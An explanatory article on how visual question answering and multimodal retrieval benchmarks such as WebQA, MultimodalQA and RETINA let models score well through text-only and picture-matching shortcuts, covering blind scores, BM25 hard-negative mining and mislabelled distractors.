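# Building visual question answering benchmarks that resist shortcuts: hard negatives and balanced answers

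## How a model can pass a visual question test without looking

Visual question answering is the task of answering questions about an image in ordinary language, such as how many slices of pizza there are or whether it looks like rain. Researchers use it to test how much a model (a program that has learned from examples) can make out in a picture. They run the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right.

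Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task its general form in *VQA*. They had online workers write three questions for each of about 205,000 photographs, and told them to ask only questions that required the image. Ten other workers then answered each question. Even so, a model that the team trained on the questions alone scored 50.4%, and their best model with the image scored 57.8%, about 7 points more. People scored 40.8% without the image and 83.3% with it, a difference of about 42 points.

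Benchmark builders care about this because readers take the score as evidence of visual understanding, which can be a serious mistake. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, with every X-ray removed. On held-out questions, the model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, even though it could not read X-rays.

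### Two forms of the task

In the 2015 form of the task, the image comes with the question. Someone searching the web has a question but still has to find the right picture. *WebQA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for this second form. One of its questions is which of two named festivals, one in Austria and one in Japan, has a castle visible in the background. The model has to find a photograph of each festival, check both for a castle, and reply in a sentence.

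Each WebQA question comes with about 40 candidate sources. A source is either a short text passage or an image with a written description. Usually one or two are gold sources, which annotators marked as needed for the answer. The rest are distractors, which should not support it. The model first picks sources and then writes a full-sentence answer from them. It gets one score for its choice of sources and another for its answer. The answer score combines fluency with a check for the right keywords. In a much harder setting, the model must search the entire collection of some 900,000 sources.

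The benchmark has two folds. Image questions have images as their gold sources, and text questions have passages. No question requires both an image and a separate passage.

| | Image questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gold sources per question (average) | 1.4 images | 2.0 passages |
| Distractor passages (average) | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| Distractor images (average) | 15.9 | 11.6 |
| Questions that need two or more sources | 44% | 99% |
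| Questions in the test set | 3,464 | 4,076 |

(The averages add up to 33 and 28 sources, somewhat short of the 40 that Chang and colleagues give as the round figure.)

The images come with descriptions because a photograph of a festival, for example, rarely shows the festival's name. Annotators could use a description to confirm what or where something was, but the answer had to come from the picture. Chang and colleagues also sorted the image questions into categories: colour, shape, number, yes/no, a choice between named things, and everything else. They found no clear criteria for sorting the text questions. WebQA is still in use; *MMRAG-RFT* (2025), for example, describes experiments on it with a system that retrieves evidence before answering.

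### Three shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. For example, a classifier that detects cows by the grass around them fails on a cow at the beach. The paper also describes laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. For a visual question test, a shortcut can be defined more narrowly as a pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the evidence that the question's writer meant to test.

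In WebQA, the problem can start at source selection, where a model can rely on lexical overlap alone (the share of words that a question and a source have in common). Suppose the question is "What colour is the roof of the Lisbon ferry terminal?" One image has the description "Ferry terminal, Lisbon", and the other descriptions concern goats, cathedrals and steam engines. A model can find the gold source by counting shared words, without looking at any of the images. Some of this matching is legitimate, since the descriptions exist to connect a name in the question with a picture. It becomes a shortcut when the names are enough to succeed without the pictures.

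The usual defence is the hard negative, a distractor source or wrong answer option chosen because it resembles the right one. If the benchmark includes an image described as "Ferry terminal, Lisbon, waiting room", the word count no longer separates it from the correct image. WebQA mined its distractors for this kind of resemblance. The danger is a false negative, an item labelled as a distractor that actually supports the answer. If the roof is visible through the waiting-room window, a model that picks that image loses credit for a good choice.

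A model can also exploit the answer prior, which is how often each answer is correct within a question category. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the 2015 dataset, "2" is the correct answer to 39% of the questions that begin "How many", and "tennis" to 41% of those that begin "What sport is". A model that always replies "2" to "How many" questions would therefore get 39% of them right without counting anything.

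A model can often do better than always giving the most common answer by using the rest of the question. If red, blue and green are equally common answers in a colour category, always answering "red" earns only a third of the marks. But if every question about a fire engine has the answer "red" and every question about a lawn has the answer "green", a model can answer those questions correctly from the wording alone. This is a question-only correlation. Goyal and colleagues found that "yes" is right for 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock", while "no" is right for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". The clock questions are skewed because the workers could see the photograph as they wrote the questions, and people don't ask about a clock tower unless there is one.

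### Majority baseline, blind score and vision-blind gap

The majority baseline is the score that a model would get by always giving the commonest answer in a category:

majority baseline = the largest P(answer given category)

The blind score is a model's score when the tester withholds the image. The vision-blind gap is the model's score with the image minus its blind score. The invented test below has six colour questions and four yes/no questions. A tick marks a correct answer.

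| Question | Correct answer | Majority answer | Model without image | Model with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the banana? | yellow | red | yellow ✓ | yellow ✓ |
| What colour is the school bus? | yellow | red | yellow ✓ | yellow ✓ |
| What colour is the fire engine? | red | red ✓ | red ✓ | red ✓ |
| What colour is the chapel door? | red | red ✓ | brown | red ✓ |
| What colour is the rowing boat? | red | red ✓ | white | red ✓ |
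| What colour is the kite? | blue | red | red | green |
| Is there a clock on the tower? | yes | yes ✓ | yes ✓ | yes ✓ |
| Is there a bench in the park? | yes | yes ✓ | yes ✓ | yes ✓ |
| Do you see a dog? | yes | yes ✓ | yes ✓ | yes ✓ |
| Is the man standing? | no | yes | no ✓ | yes |

The majority baseline is 3/6 (50%) for colour and 3/4 (75%) for yes/no, or 6/10 (60%) over the whole test. The blind score is higher, at 70%, because words like "banana" and "bus" give information beyond the question's category. With the image, the model scores 80%, so the vision-blind gap is 10 points.

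The gap is a net figure. In the toy test, the image corrected two answers (the door and the boat) and spoiled one (the standing man). A blind score of 70% also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image on those seven questions when it had one. It may well have looked at the banana, but we can't tell from a question it also gets right without the image.

Real benchmarks produce results similar to the toy one's. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test on computer-generated objects and scenes. With the images removed, all three models checked this way answered "0" to every question in one task and "3" to every question in another, scoring 51% and 43%. A constant answer's score equals the share of questions for which it is correct. In a further task, the best model scored 90.0% with the images, 13 points more than the 77.0% it would have scored by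 always giving the most common answer.

Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks and found that on average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. That ratio somewhat overstates how much the models can work out without images, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, on which random guessing scores 50%. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 65.5% with them. Chance accounts for 20 points of that score, something in the text or in the model's training for another 24, and the images for the remaining 21.5.

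The accuracy a model gains from seeing the image varies widely between kinds of material. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measured this gain in ten domains and found it ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. The gain also varies between models. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answering the same 960 items scored from 57% to 94% with the image and from 49% to 60% without it.

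A blind score also depends on how the tester withholds the image. Some models cannot run without an image, so *HumanVQA* gives them a plain grey picture instead. The prompt also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without images, once with no comment and once with an instruction that said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three, so a tester who mentions the missing image may underestimate how much of the benchmark a model can answer without it. Removing the images from WebQA still leaves the descriptions and passages, so a question-only model, which receives no sources, is the stricter check there.

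### What the model already knows and what the test repeats

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut that can give a model a high score without the image, knowledge-based and statistical. A knowledge-based shortcut uses what the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. Refrigerators come in standard sizes, so a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without seeing the kitchen. *ZoomGain* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark meant to test fine visual detail. Two small models were asked what the person was doing with the watering can, and both correctly answered that the person was watering plants, without the image or any answer options.

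The same knowledge produces errors when the picture is unusual. Chang and colleagues asked a model what a sculpted bust in a Prague library wears on its head, and it answered "a helmet", although the bust wears a flower wreath. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues used a question about bananas as an example of one with a guessable answer. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a current model can still answer "yellow" for bananas that are visibly some other colour.

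Statistical shortcuts come from the benchmark itself. In VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout and contents of rooms on video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, some questions ask which of two objects is closer. Brown and colleagues found that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, and that a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that involve one. A model can't infer these patterns from general knowledge, so it has to learn them from the benchmark's answers or from training questions with the same patterns.

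The two kinds of shortcut show up differently in blind scores. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems with images, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, and in a separate comparison Brown and colleagues found that blind scores rose with the size of the language model, as one would expect if the models were relying on knowledge. On VSI-Bench, blind scores did not rise this way with larger language models. A builder can balance the answer counts so that "2" is no longer a good guess, but balancing answers across a whole category of object heights does little to stop a model from guessing a refrigerator's height from what is typical, unless the builder adds refrigerators of unusual height.

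Brown and colleagues also distinguish between biased training data, from which a model learns a shortcut, and an exploitable test set, on which a shortcut raises the score wherever it was learned. Either can occur alone. If a model trained almost entirely on yellow bananas is tested on a set full of green ones, its score drops, as it should. When the same process generates the training and test questions, the model can learn shortcuts that also work on the test. Brown and colleagues gave a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, extra training on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's own templates but with different rooms. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The vision-blind gap, which is the difference between these two scores, grew by only 1.6 points, so reporting only the score with the video would have made the gain in spatial understanding look like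 20 points.

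## Distractor sources chosen to share the question's words

The distractors in WebQA determine how hard the gold sources are to find. If WebQA had drawn them at random from the whole collection, few would have shared more than a common word or two with the question. A system could then usually have found the gold sources by counting shared words, as with the Lisbon ferry terminal, and the retrieval score would have measured little beyond word overlap.

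Builders avoid this with hard-negative mining. They search a large collection for sources that resemble the right one, for example in wording or appearance, then filter out any that would support the answer. The first step makes the second harder, because a passage that closely matches a question is also more likely to answer it.

### How BM25 scores a passage

The usual way to rank passages by word overlap is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that remains a standard baseline. Nguyen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SERVAL*, describe it as relying purely on lexical matching, so a passage gets no credit for expressing the same thing in other words. BM25 gives each question word that appears in the passage a value and adds the values up:

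value of a word = rarity × count × (k + 1) / (count + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here "count" is the number of times the word appears in the passage. Rarity is high for words that few passages contain. One common formula for rarity is ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

The constants k and b, often set to 1.2 and 0.75, limit the effect of repetition and length. In a passage of average length, a second appearance of a word raises its value by 37.5%, and further repetition can't raise it beyond 2.2 times the original. A word that appears once in a passage of twice the average length counts for only 71% of its rarity, which keeps long passages from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

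Here is an invented question in WebQA's style: "How many arches does the stone bridge at Torvick have?" Search systems commonly ignore words like "how" and "the". Suppose the collection has 1,000 passages, of which 4 contain "Torvick", 10 "arches", 40 "bridge" and 60 "stone". The rarities of these words are then 5.4, 4.6, 3.2 and 2.8. Each passage below has 17 words. If that is also the average length, a shared word that appears once adds exactly its rarity to the score.

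| Passage | Role | Shared words | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Torvick crossing, built of local granite, carries the coast road over the river on seven arches. | Gold source | Torvick, arches | 10.0 |
| The farmer built a stone wall to keep goats out of the vegetable garden behind the house. | Random distractor | stone | 2.8 |
| Masons repaired the stone bridge at Torvick after a flood in 1870 damaged two of its arches. | Hard negative | Torvick, arches, bridge, stone | 16.0 |

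If the passage about the farmer's wall is the only distractor, BM25 easily finds the gold source. When the passage about the masons is added, BM25 ranks it first because it repeats the question's wording, while the gold passage uses "crossing" and "granite". Even if the gold passage contained "bridge", it would score only 13.2. To choose correctly, a model has to distinguish the number of arches repaired from the total number in the bridge.

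Word overlap with the question stops being useful for choosing between the gold source and a hard negative when each has the higher overlap about half the time. If the hard negative always had more, a model could learn to reject the source with the most overlap.

### How WebQA's builders found their distractors

Chang and colleagues used a different procedure for each fold and each kind of distractor.

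| Questions | Distractors | How the builders chose them | Average per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Passages | Wikipedia passages containing noun phrases from the question; kept those with the highest overlap that lacked the answer | 14.6 |
| Text | Images | Images and captions from the same Wikipedia pages; kept those with high overlap | 11.6 |
| Image | Passages | Wikipedia passages found through noun chunks in the question, with overlap limited | 15.3 |
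| Image | Images | Images with similar descriptions and images with a similar appearance | 15.9 |

The procedure for text questions resembles the Torvick example. A noun phrase is a noun together with the words that belong to it, such as "the stone bridge at Torvick". Searching for such phrases finds passages about the right subject. Ranking these passages by overlap puts those worded most like the question first, and the answer check removes any that mention seven arches. The passage about the masons would remain after these steps.

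According to Bing's *Introducing WebQA*, a 2021 blog post by the same team, the builders also formed about 8,000 clusters of similar subjects whose passages had little wording in common, and showed each question writer four passages at a time. When a question needs two passages that share few words, a model that has found one can't find the other simply by looking for similar wording.

For image questions, annotators saw six related images and wrote three questions with answers, each using one or two of the images. They had to avoid simple facts, such as how many wheels a car has, and anything a text search would easily answer. They also had to avoid questions tied to one particular image, such as "What is the man on the left holding?" A question therefore generally has to name its subject, so some word matching is unavoidable in this fold.

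Bing gives the example "What color is the belly of a green tree frog?" A photograph of the frog shows the answer, white, but none of the candidate passages states it. The distractors include passages about other parts of the frog's body and material on other species, such as the European tree frog and the Pacific tree frog.

Chang and colleagues limited how much the passages in this fold overlap with the question to avoid false negatives. A passage that contained "green tree frog", "belly" and "color" would quite likely state that the belly is white. In the text fold, they handled this risk by checking whether a passage referred to the answer. That check works less well for the many image questions with answers like "yes" or "two", because a passage can establish that a tower has a clock without containing the word "yes". The drawback of limiting overlap is that a word-matching model can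 reject these passages more easily than the ones in the text fold.

The builders found image distractors by using Bing's image search on the text attached to images and a Bing tool that finds visually similar images. Similar descriptions make word matching harder, and similar appearance makes crude picture recognition harder. If only one candidate image showed a frog, a model could pick it by recognising a frog, without knowing the species. With several green frogs, it needs the description to tell which one is the green tree frog.

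That last step is word matching again, though. A distractor is often wrong because it shows a different thing with a different name. A photograph of a Pacific tree frog can look almost identical to the gold image, but its description lacks the word "green". Name matching can't rule out distractors that share the subject's full name but don't show the relevant part, such as a photograph of the green tree frog from above. These distractors are also the hardest to check for false negatives, since some of the belly might be visible.

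### What the retrieval scores show

Chang and colleagues scored source selection with F1, which combines precision (the share of the chosen sources that are gold) and recall (the share of the gold sources that the model chose):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has two gold sources and a model picks three sources, only one of them gold, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4. Accuracy would be misleading because nearly all the candidates are distractors. Yarrabelly and Mittal (2025) note in *Multimodal Multihop Source Retrieval for Web Question Answering* that a system could be about 92% accurate by rejecting every source.

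In the original experiments from 2021, models chose from each question's list of candidates. BM25 can't process pictures, so it ranked images by their descriptions, and it reached an F1 of 25.6 on image questions. The strongest alternative was VLP, a neural network pretrained on images with captions, which Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on WebQA's gold sources and distractors. VLP reached 68.1 on image questions, and Yarrabelly and Mittal report that it scored 69.5 on text questions.

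The gap of 42.5 points on image questions shows that word overlap with the question was a poor guide to the gold sources, as the builders intended. Some of the gap may instead come from the cutoff used for BM25. BM25 ranks sources but doesn't decide how many to keep, so its F1 depends on where the experimenter cuts off the list. If a question has one gold image and the experimenter always keeps the top two sources, even a perfect ranking gets an F1 of only 67.

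The gap also doesn't show that VLP used the pictures. Unlike BM25, VLP could process images and had also been trained on WebQA. The training alone could have taught it that a "crossing" can be a bridge. It could also have taught VLP that questions about colour have images as their gold sources, which would let it discard all 15.3 passages regardless of their content. Sources that people chose may also differ in other ways from sources that a search tool found. A fairer test of vision would be to train the same model on WebQA with the descriptions but not the pictures, and measure how far its F1 falls.

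In the harder setting, systems had to search the entire collection. Chang and colleagues tested BM25 and a two-stage system in which CLIP picked 20 sources and VLP chose among them. CLIP represents images and text in a common form so that it can compare them.

| F1 when searching the entire collection | Image questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 20.4 | 28.2 |
| CLIP, then VLP | 21.7 | 26.0 |

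The score of BM25, a word-matching system, fell by only about 5 points on image questions, from 25.6 to 20.4, when the number of candidates rose from around 33 to some 900,000. The fall should have been much larger if the distractors on the short list had been random, because a random list would contain few of the collection's close matches. The small fall is probably the best evidence in these results that the mining worked.

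On text questions, BM25 beat the two-stage neural system by about 2 points. So a question's wording remained a useful clue to its sources, probably in part because annotators could see the gold passages while writing the question. The result is weaker evidence of how well VLP judges sources, since VLP could not recover a gold source that CLIP had left out of the 20 candidates it selected.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because later systems improved on them, partly by using hard negatives in training. In contrastive training, a model learns to represent a question close to its gold source and far from wrong ones. If the wrong sources are random, the model can succeed by telling topics apart, so hard negatives are used to make it learn finer distinctions. *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that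 a retriever called UniVL-DR set the best score on WebQA's retrieval task with this method. However, a high score is harder to interpret if the model was trained on distractors from the same mining procedure as those in the test, because it may have become good at rejecting what that procedure tends to find.

### MultimodalQA's alternative

*MultimodalQA* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the same year as WebQA, has 29,918 questions about Wikipedia tables, passages and images. Each question comes with exactly ten paragraphs, of which one or two are gold. Talmor and colleagues chose the others with DPR, a neural retriever that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and scores how well the two lists match. DPR can give a high score to a passage about a "granite crossing" when the question is about a "stone bridge", so its distractors can resemble the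 question in meaning without sharing its words.

That makes them harder for a model that works like DPR, but not necessarily for one that counts words. In the Torvick example, DPR might wrongly retrieve a passage about an unnamed granite crossing with seven arches, but BM25 would give that passage only 4.6, compared with 10.0 for the gold source. Mining by one measure of similarity mostly protects against models that rely on that measure. WebQA's text fold uses ranking by overlap, so it targets word matching more directly.

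Talmor and colleagues excluded any distractor that contained the exact answer or came from the same article as a gold paragraph. They also kept the distractors for training separate from those for evaluation, which stops a model from memorising that a particular passage is always wrong. Excluding the gold article lowers the risk of false negatives, but it also removes some of the most confusing candidates. The passage about the masons, for example, might well come from the article on the Torvick bridge.

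The procedure for images was simpler. For each question about a single image, the builders added up to 15 distractor images, drawn at random from the subjects in the same Wikipedia table. If the table lists an actor's films, the distractors are posters of the actor's other films, so even a random draw gives related images. Unlike WebQA's visual search, it doesn't single out the images that look most like the gold image. Questions about a whole set of images, such as which of several statues features a horse, got no extra distractors because the set already includes the wrong statues.

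Talmor and colleagues also weakened word matching by changing the questions. Their software combined simple questions into longer ones by replacing a name with a description. For example, "Where was Barack Obama born?" becomes "Where was the 44th president of the USA born?" A passage about Obama's birth may share few words with the new question, and a model has to identify the president before it can look for his name. About 60% of the benchmark's questions are combined in this or a similar way. Workers then rewrote these questions in natural English, and received a bonus if a baseline model answered their first version correctly but failed on a revised one.

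This defence works even with ordinary distractors, because it removes the name that a system could have matched directly to the gold source. But a system could still match the phrase "44th president of the USA" to a passage that identifies Obama, then match his name to the gold source.

### Matching pictures instead of words

When the question includes a picture, a retriever can take a similar shortcut with images. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a building and asks who designed it. The retriever has to find the right Wikipedia article, and each article has a picture of its main subject. If the user's photograph and the article's picture show the same building, the retriever can match the two and ignore the question's words.

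Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, tested how far this works on existing benchmarks. They trained a retriever called MuKA with the question's text removed, so that it had only the photograph to go on. On Encyclopedic VQA, a benchmark built from Wikipedia articles, it kept nearly 90% of the recall of the version that also had the text. (Recall here is the share of questions for which the right article appears among the top few results.)

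Their own benchmark, RETINA, breaks the match between the two pictures. The main subject of an article is always the answer, and the picture shows something else that the article mentions. For example, the article on the Pennine Cycleway, a cycle route in northern England, mentions that the route crosses a dam at Scammonden Reservoir. The picture shows the reservoir, and the question asks which cycling path crosses the dam of "this reservoir" and also passes through Cumbria. The question never names the reservoir, so the model needs the picture to identify it. The detail about Cumbria is meant to rule out other cycle paths.

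For RETINA, Lee and colleagues used a language model to generate questions and then rephrase them to reduce their overlap with the article. Before the rephrasing, BM25, which matches words, could find the right article among its top five results for about 37% of the questions. Lee and colleagues discarded the 25% for which it still could afterwards. WebQA kept its questions as they were and added sources that would mislead a word matcher.

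Three annotators examined 6,800 automatically generated questions and found 98.4% factually valid, but only 29% were fit for the test set. Most of the rejected questions had several correct answers, and about a fifth could be answered without the picture. The final test set has 2,000 questions, half of which have target articles that also appear in the training data.

The table shows the percentage of questions for which each retriever placed the right article in its top five. All three retrievers were trained on both Encyclopedic VQA and RETINA.

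| Retriever | Pictures stored with each article | Encyclopedic VQA | RETINA, articles seen in training | RETINA, unseen articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreFLMR | none | 63.9 | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| MuKA | main subject | 64.9 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| MIMIR | main subject and related things | 65.8 | 43.2 | 36.9 |

MuKA fell from 64.9 to 8.6, but PreFLMR, which stores no pictures, fell almost as far, so the loss of a shortcut through stored pictures may not explain all of MuKA's drop. RETINA's questions are also harder because they are indirect and its builders chose them to defeat word matching. PreFLMR may also have relied on a similar shortcut, since it receives the question's picture and can match it to an article's text. The models' ranking is more telling than the size of the drop. MuKA did slightly better than PreFLMR on Encyclopedic VQA but slightly worse on RETINA, where storing a picture of the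 main subject had become a small handicap.

Lee and colleagues then examined MuKA's retrieval errors. They defined a hard distractor as an article whose main subject is the thing in the question's picture but which lacks the information needed. For the cycling question, this would be the article on Scammonden Reservoir. The builders had removed cases in which the related thing's own article refers back to the answer, so that such an article would not be a false negative. MuKA ranked a hard distractor first more often than it ranked the right article first, and the problem was worse for unseen articles. In 78% of the cases where it retrieved a distractor, the right article was not in its top five. This is more direct evidence of picture matching than the low recall, because these distractors are the articles that picture matching would return.

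MuKA made these errors even though it had trained on RETINA. Its collection had no picture of the reservoir with the Pennine Cycleway article, so an image match could only lead it to the wrong article. MIMIR, which Lee and colleagues built on top of MuKA, stores an average of 4.3 extra pictures per article of things the article mentions. It consistently ranked the right articles above the distractors. The gain came from what the extra pictures showed. When Lee and colleagues gave MuKA the same number of crops and flips of each article's main picture instead, its recall on seen articles fell from 20.8 to 17.2.

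MIMIR's success also shows a limit of RETINA's defence. Once the article on the cycleway comes with a picture of the reservoir, a retriever can again narrow the search by matching pictures. The question's text still matters, since several articles may include that reservoir, but MIMIR kept slightly more than half of its recall on RETINA when given only the picture.

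## When mined distractors contain the answer or give themselves away

The more closely a distractor resembles the gold source, the more likely it is to support the answer. Another passage about the Torvick bridge is harder to reject than one about a farmer's wall, but it may also mention the seven arches. Mining for close matches therefore produces false negatives along with useful hard negatives.

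Part of the problem is that nobody has labelled most of the sources. *ARHN* (2026), a paper on relabelling hard negatives, attributes false negatives to incomplete annotation and to pooling bias, which arises when annotators judge only the passages that certain search systems found. According to *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), an assessor building a training set marks the relevant passages among a few shown for each query, and researchers assume every other passage in the collection is irrelevant.

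False negatives also harm training because the model learns to reject sources that answer the question. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that dealing with false negatives raised the score of a method using mined negatives on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, from 81.9 to 84.1.

### What an answer check misses

WebQA's answer check for text questions removes passages that state the answer outright. It wouldn't remove a passage saying that the Torvick bridge stands on six piers between its banks, although a reader can work out from this that the bridge has seven arches.

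The check is weaker still when the answer combines several sources, as it does for almost all of WebQA's text questions. One question asks how many years passed between the flight of the first jet airliner and the release of the Boeing 727. One gold passage dates the flight to 1948, the other dates the 727 to 1960, and the answer is 12 years. Neither passage contains "12 years", so a distractor that gave either date would also pass the check. A model that used such a distractor could answer correctly and still lose credit for its choice of sources.

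A word search can check a picture's description but not the picture itself. Another WebQA question asks for the colour of the dome of the Royal Mosque in Isfahan, which is blue. A search for images with a similar description or appearance is likely to find other photographs of the same mosque. Most would show the blue dome, but few would mention "blue" in their descriptions. Chang and colleagues don't describe any answer check for image distractors.

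A better check needs a model that can judge whether a source answers the question. One method in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* re-scores the mined negatives with a cross-encoder, a slow but accurate model that processes the question and the passage together. It then drops the negatives that probably answer the question. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* uses language models in two stages to save money. GPT-4o-mini looks for mislabelled passages among each query's negatives, and the more accurate GPT-4o repeats the check only for queries where the cheaper model found one. The team then either removes the passages that GPT-4o judges relevant or relabels them as correct.

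A judge of this kind also makes mistakes, and it is most likely to make them on good hard negatives. If it wrongly decides that the passage about masons repairing two of the Torvick bridge's arches answers the question, it will remove a distractor the builder wanted.

### How common false negatives are

Wasserman, Pony and colleagues (2025), in *REAL-MM-RAG*, estimated how many apparent retrieval errors are labelling errors. They ran ColQwen, a retriever that searches images of document pages, on three benchmarks and took 50 queries from each where the top-ranked page counted as wrong. Five annotators then judged whether that page could answer the query.

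| Benchmark | Share of apparent errors that could answer the query |
|---|---|
| ViDoRe | 86.9% |
| MMLongBench | 77.8% |
| REAL-MM-RAG | 31.9% |

ColQwen scored around 90 out of 100 on ViDoRe, and mislabelling may explain most of the gap to a perfect score. For their own benchmark, Wasserman and colleagues had a vision-language model (a model that processes images and text) check every query against every page, and kept only the queries that exactly one page could answer. This made false negatives much less common, but they still accounted for nearly a third of the remaining errors.

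These rates don't apply to distractors in general, because a good retriever's top-ranked "error" is the distractor most likely to be a false negative. *MRMR* (2025), a retrieval benchmark with expert-level material, reports false negative rates of only 2.5% and 3.3% in two groups of tasks. Those are shares of the top-ranked documents that people audited, not of the apparent errors alone, so they aren't comparable with the rates above. *MRMR*'s annotators had also looked for similar queries and checked each one's documents against the others, which should have caught many false negatives early.

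WebQA has about 1.4 million question-distractor pairs, too many for people to check one by one. Two or three workers validated each question and confirmed, among other things, that its gold sources were not interchangeable. WebQA's datasheet describes the released version as "clean". When people chose sources themselves, their choices matched the labels with an F1 of 90.5. This suggests blatant false negatives are not the norm, although someone who has found a good source may not look for a second.

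### Right answers from wrong sources

Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, studied WebQA questions that models answered correctly after retrieving the wrong sources. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, gives detailed figures for image questions. The team wanted to know how often models answer from memory, and defined the Unsupported Correctness Rate (UCR) for this purpose:

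UCR = P(the answer is correct, given that no retrieved source is gold)

For example, when GPT-4o chose its own sources, it found no gold source for 401 questions and still answered 104 of them correctly. Its UCR was 104/401, or 0.26.

The table gives the UCR for each pair of retriever and answering model. CLIP-DPR is a version of CLIP trained on WebQA, and MH-VoLTA is the team's own answering model, also trained on WebQA.

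| Retriever | Retrieval score | Qwen2 | Qwen2 trained on WebQA | MH-VoLTA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random distractors | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.62 | – |
| CLIP-DPR | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.64 | – |
| UniVL-DR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Qwen2 answered 26% of the questions correctly when given random distractors and 44% when given wrong sources retrieved by UniVL-DR. If the models were answering purely from memory, the choice of distractors shouldn't have mattered much. Carragher and colleagues attribute the rise to WebQA's labels, arguing that the distractors often contain enough evidence for a correct answer. A better retriever's mistakes are closer to the question, so more of them should be false negatives.

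This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Random distractors make every question a retrieval failure, whereas UniVL-DR fails on only some questions, and those may be easier to answer. A wrong image can also lead to the right answer by coincidence. A photograph of a related frog with a white belly is not evidence about the green tree frog, but a model that relies on it will correctly answer "white". A cleaner test would give the same model the same questions with random and with close distractors, and have people check which of the close ones support the answer.

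The UCR also includes guesses. Of the 11,833 image questions the paper classes as yes/no, colour, number or shape questions, 62% are yes/no, so a model that has learned WebQA's common answers can reach a high UCR without any evidence. This may be why the two models trained on WebQA start so high. The published version also reports that "parametric response rates", the rates of answering from memory, are 15–25% higher for image questions than for text questions. Easier guessing, more false negatives among images, or both could explain the difference.

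The paper calls the table's retrieval score recall, but its formula divides the number of correct sources retrieved by the total number retrieved, which is precision. The reported values don't quite fit that formula either. The paper describes passing the top two images to the answering model, and more than half of the questions have only one gold image, so average precision could not exceed about 0.72. The UCR is unaffected, because precision and recall are both zero exactly when no gold source is retrieved.

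### Gold sources that don't support the answer

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) found three kinds of problem in Encyclopedic VQA (E-VQA) and InfoSeek, two benchmarks in which a model identifies something in a picture and looks up a fact about it.

The gold article doesn't contain the answer in about 1% of E-VQA and 22% of InfoSeek. InfoSeek's answers come from Wikidata, a database of facts, but models have to find them in Wikipedia articles. The two sources don't always agree, so a model can retrieve the right article, read it correctly and still be marked wrong. For instance, InfoSeek gives the mass of a McLaren car as 1,302 kg, while the article gives 1,301 kg.

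The audit also classed 59% of E-VQA's questions and 47% of InfoSeek's as ambiguous. "How big can this plant become?", for example, doesn't specify height or width. Ambiguous questions create false negatives too. The expected answer to "When is the mating period?" is "Spring", so a check for that word would miss a passage that says "April to June" and accept it as a distractor.

To repair the benchmarks, Ma and colleagues had two language models compare each InfoSeek answer with its article, section by section, and removed a question only if both models found no support. They corrected answers that contradicted the article and added missing details to vague questions, then checked that the new wording didn't reveal the answer. The repair left 58,285 of InfoSeek's 71,335 questions. The evaluation used 1,924 of these, in which the repair had changed 76% of the questions and 39% of the answers.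 In E-VQA's 4,750 questions, it changed 49% of the questions but only 3% of the answers. Two annotators who received the right evidence then correctly answered 91.5% of a sample from InfoSeek and 92.9% of one from E-VQA.

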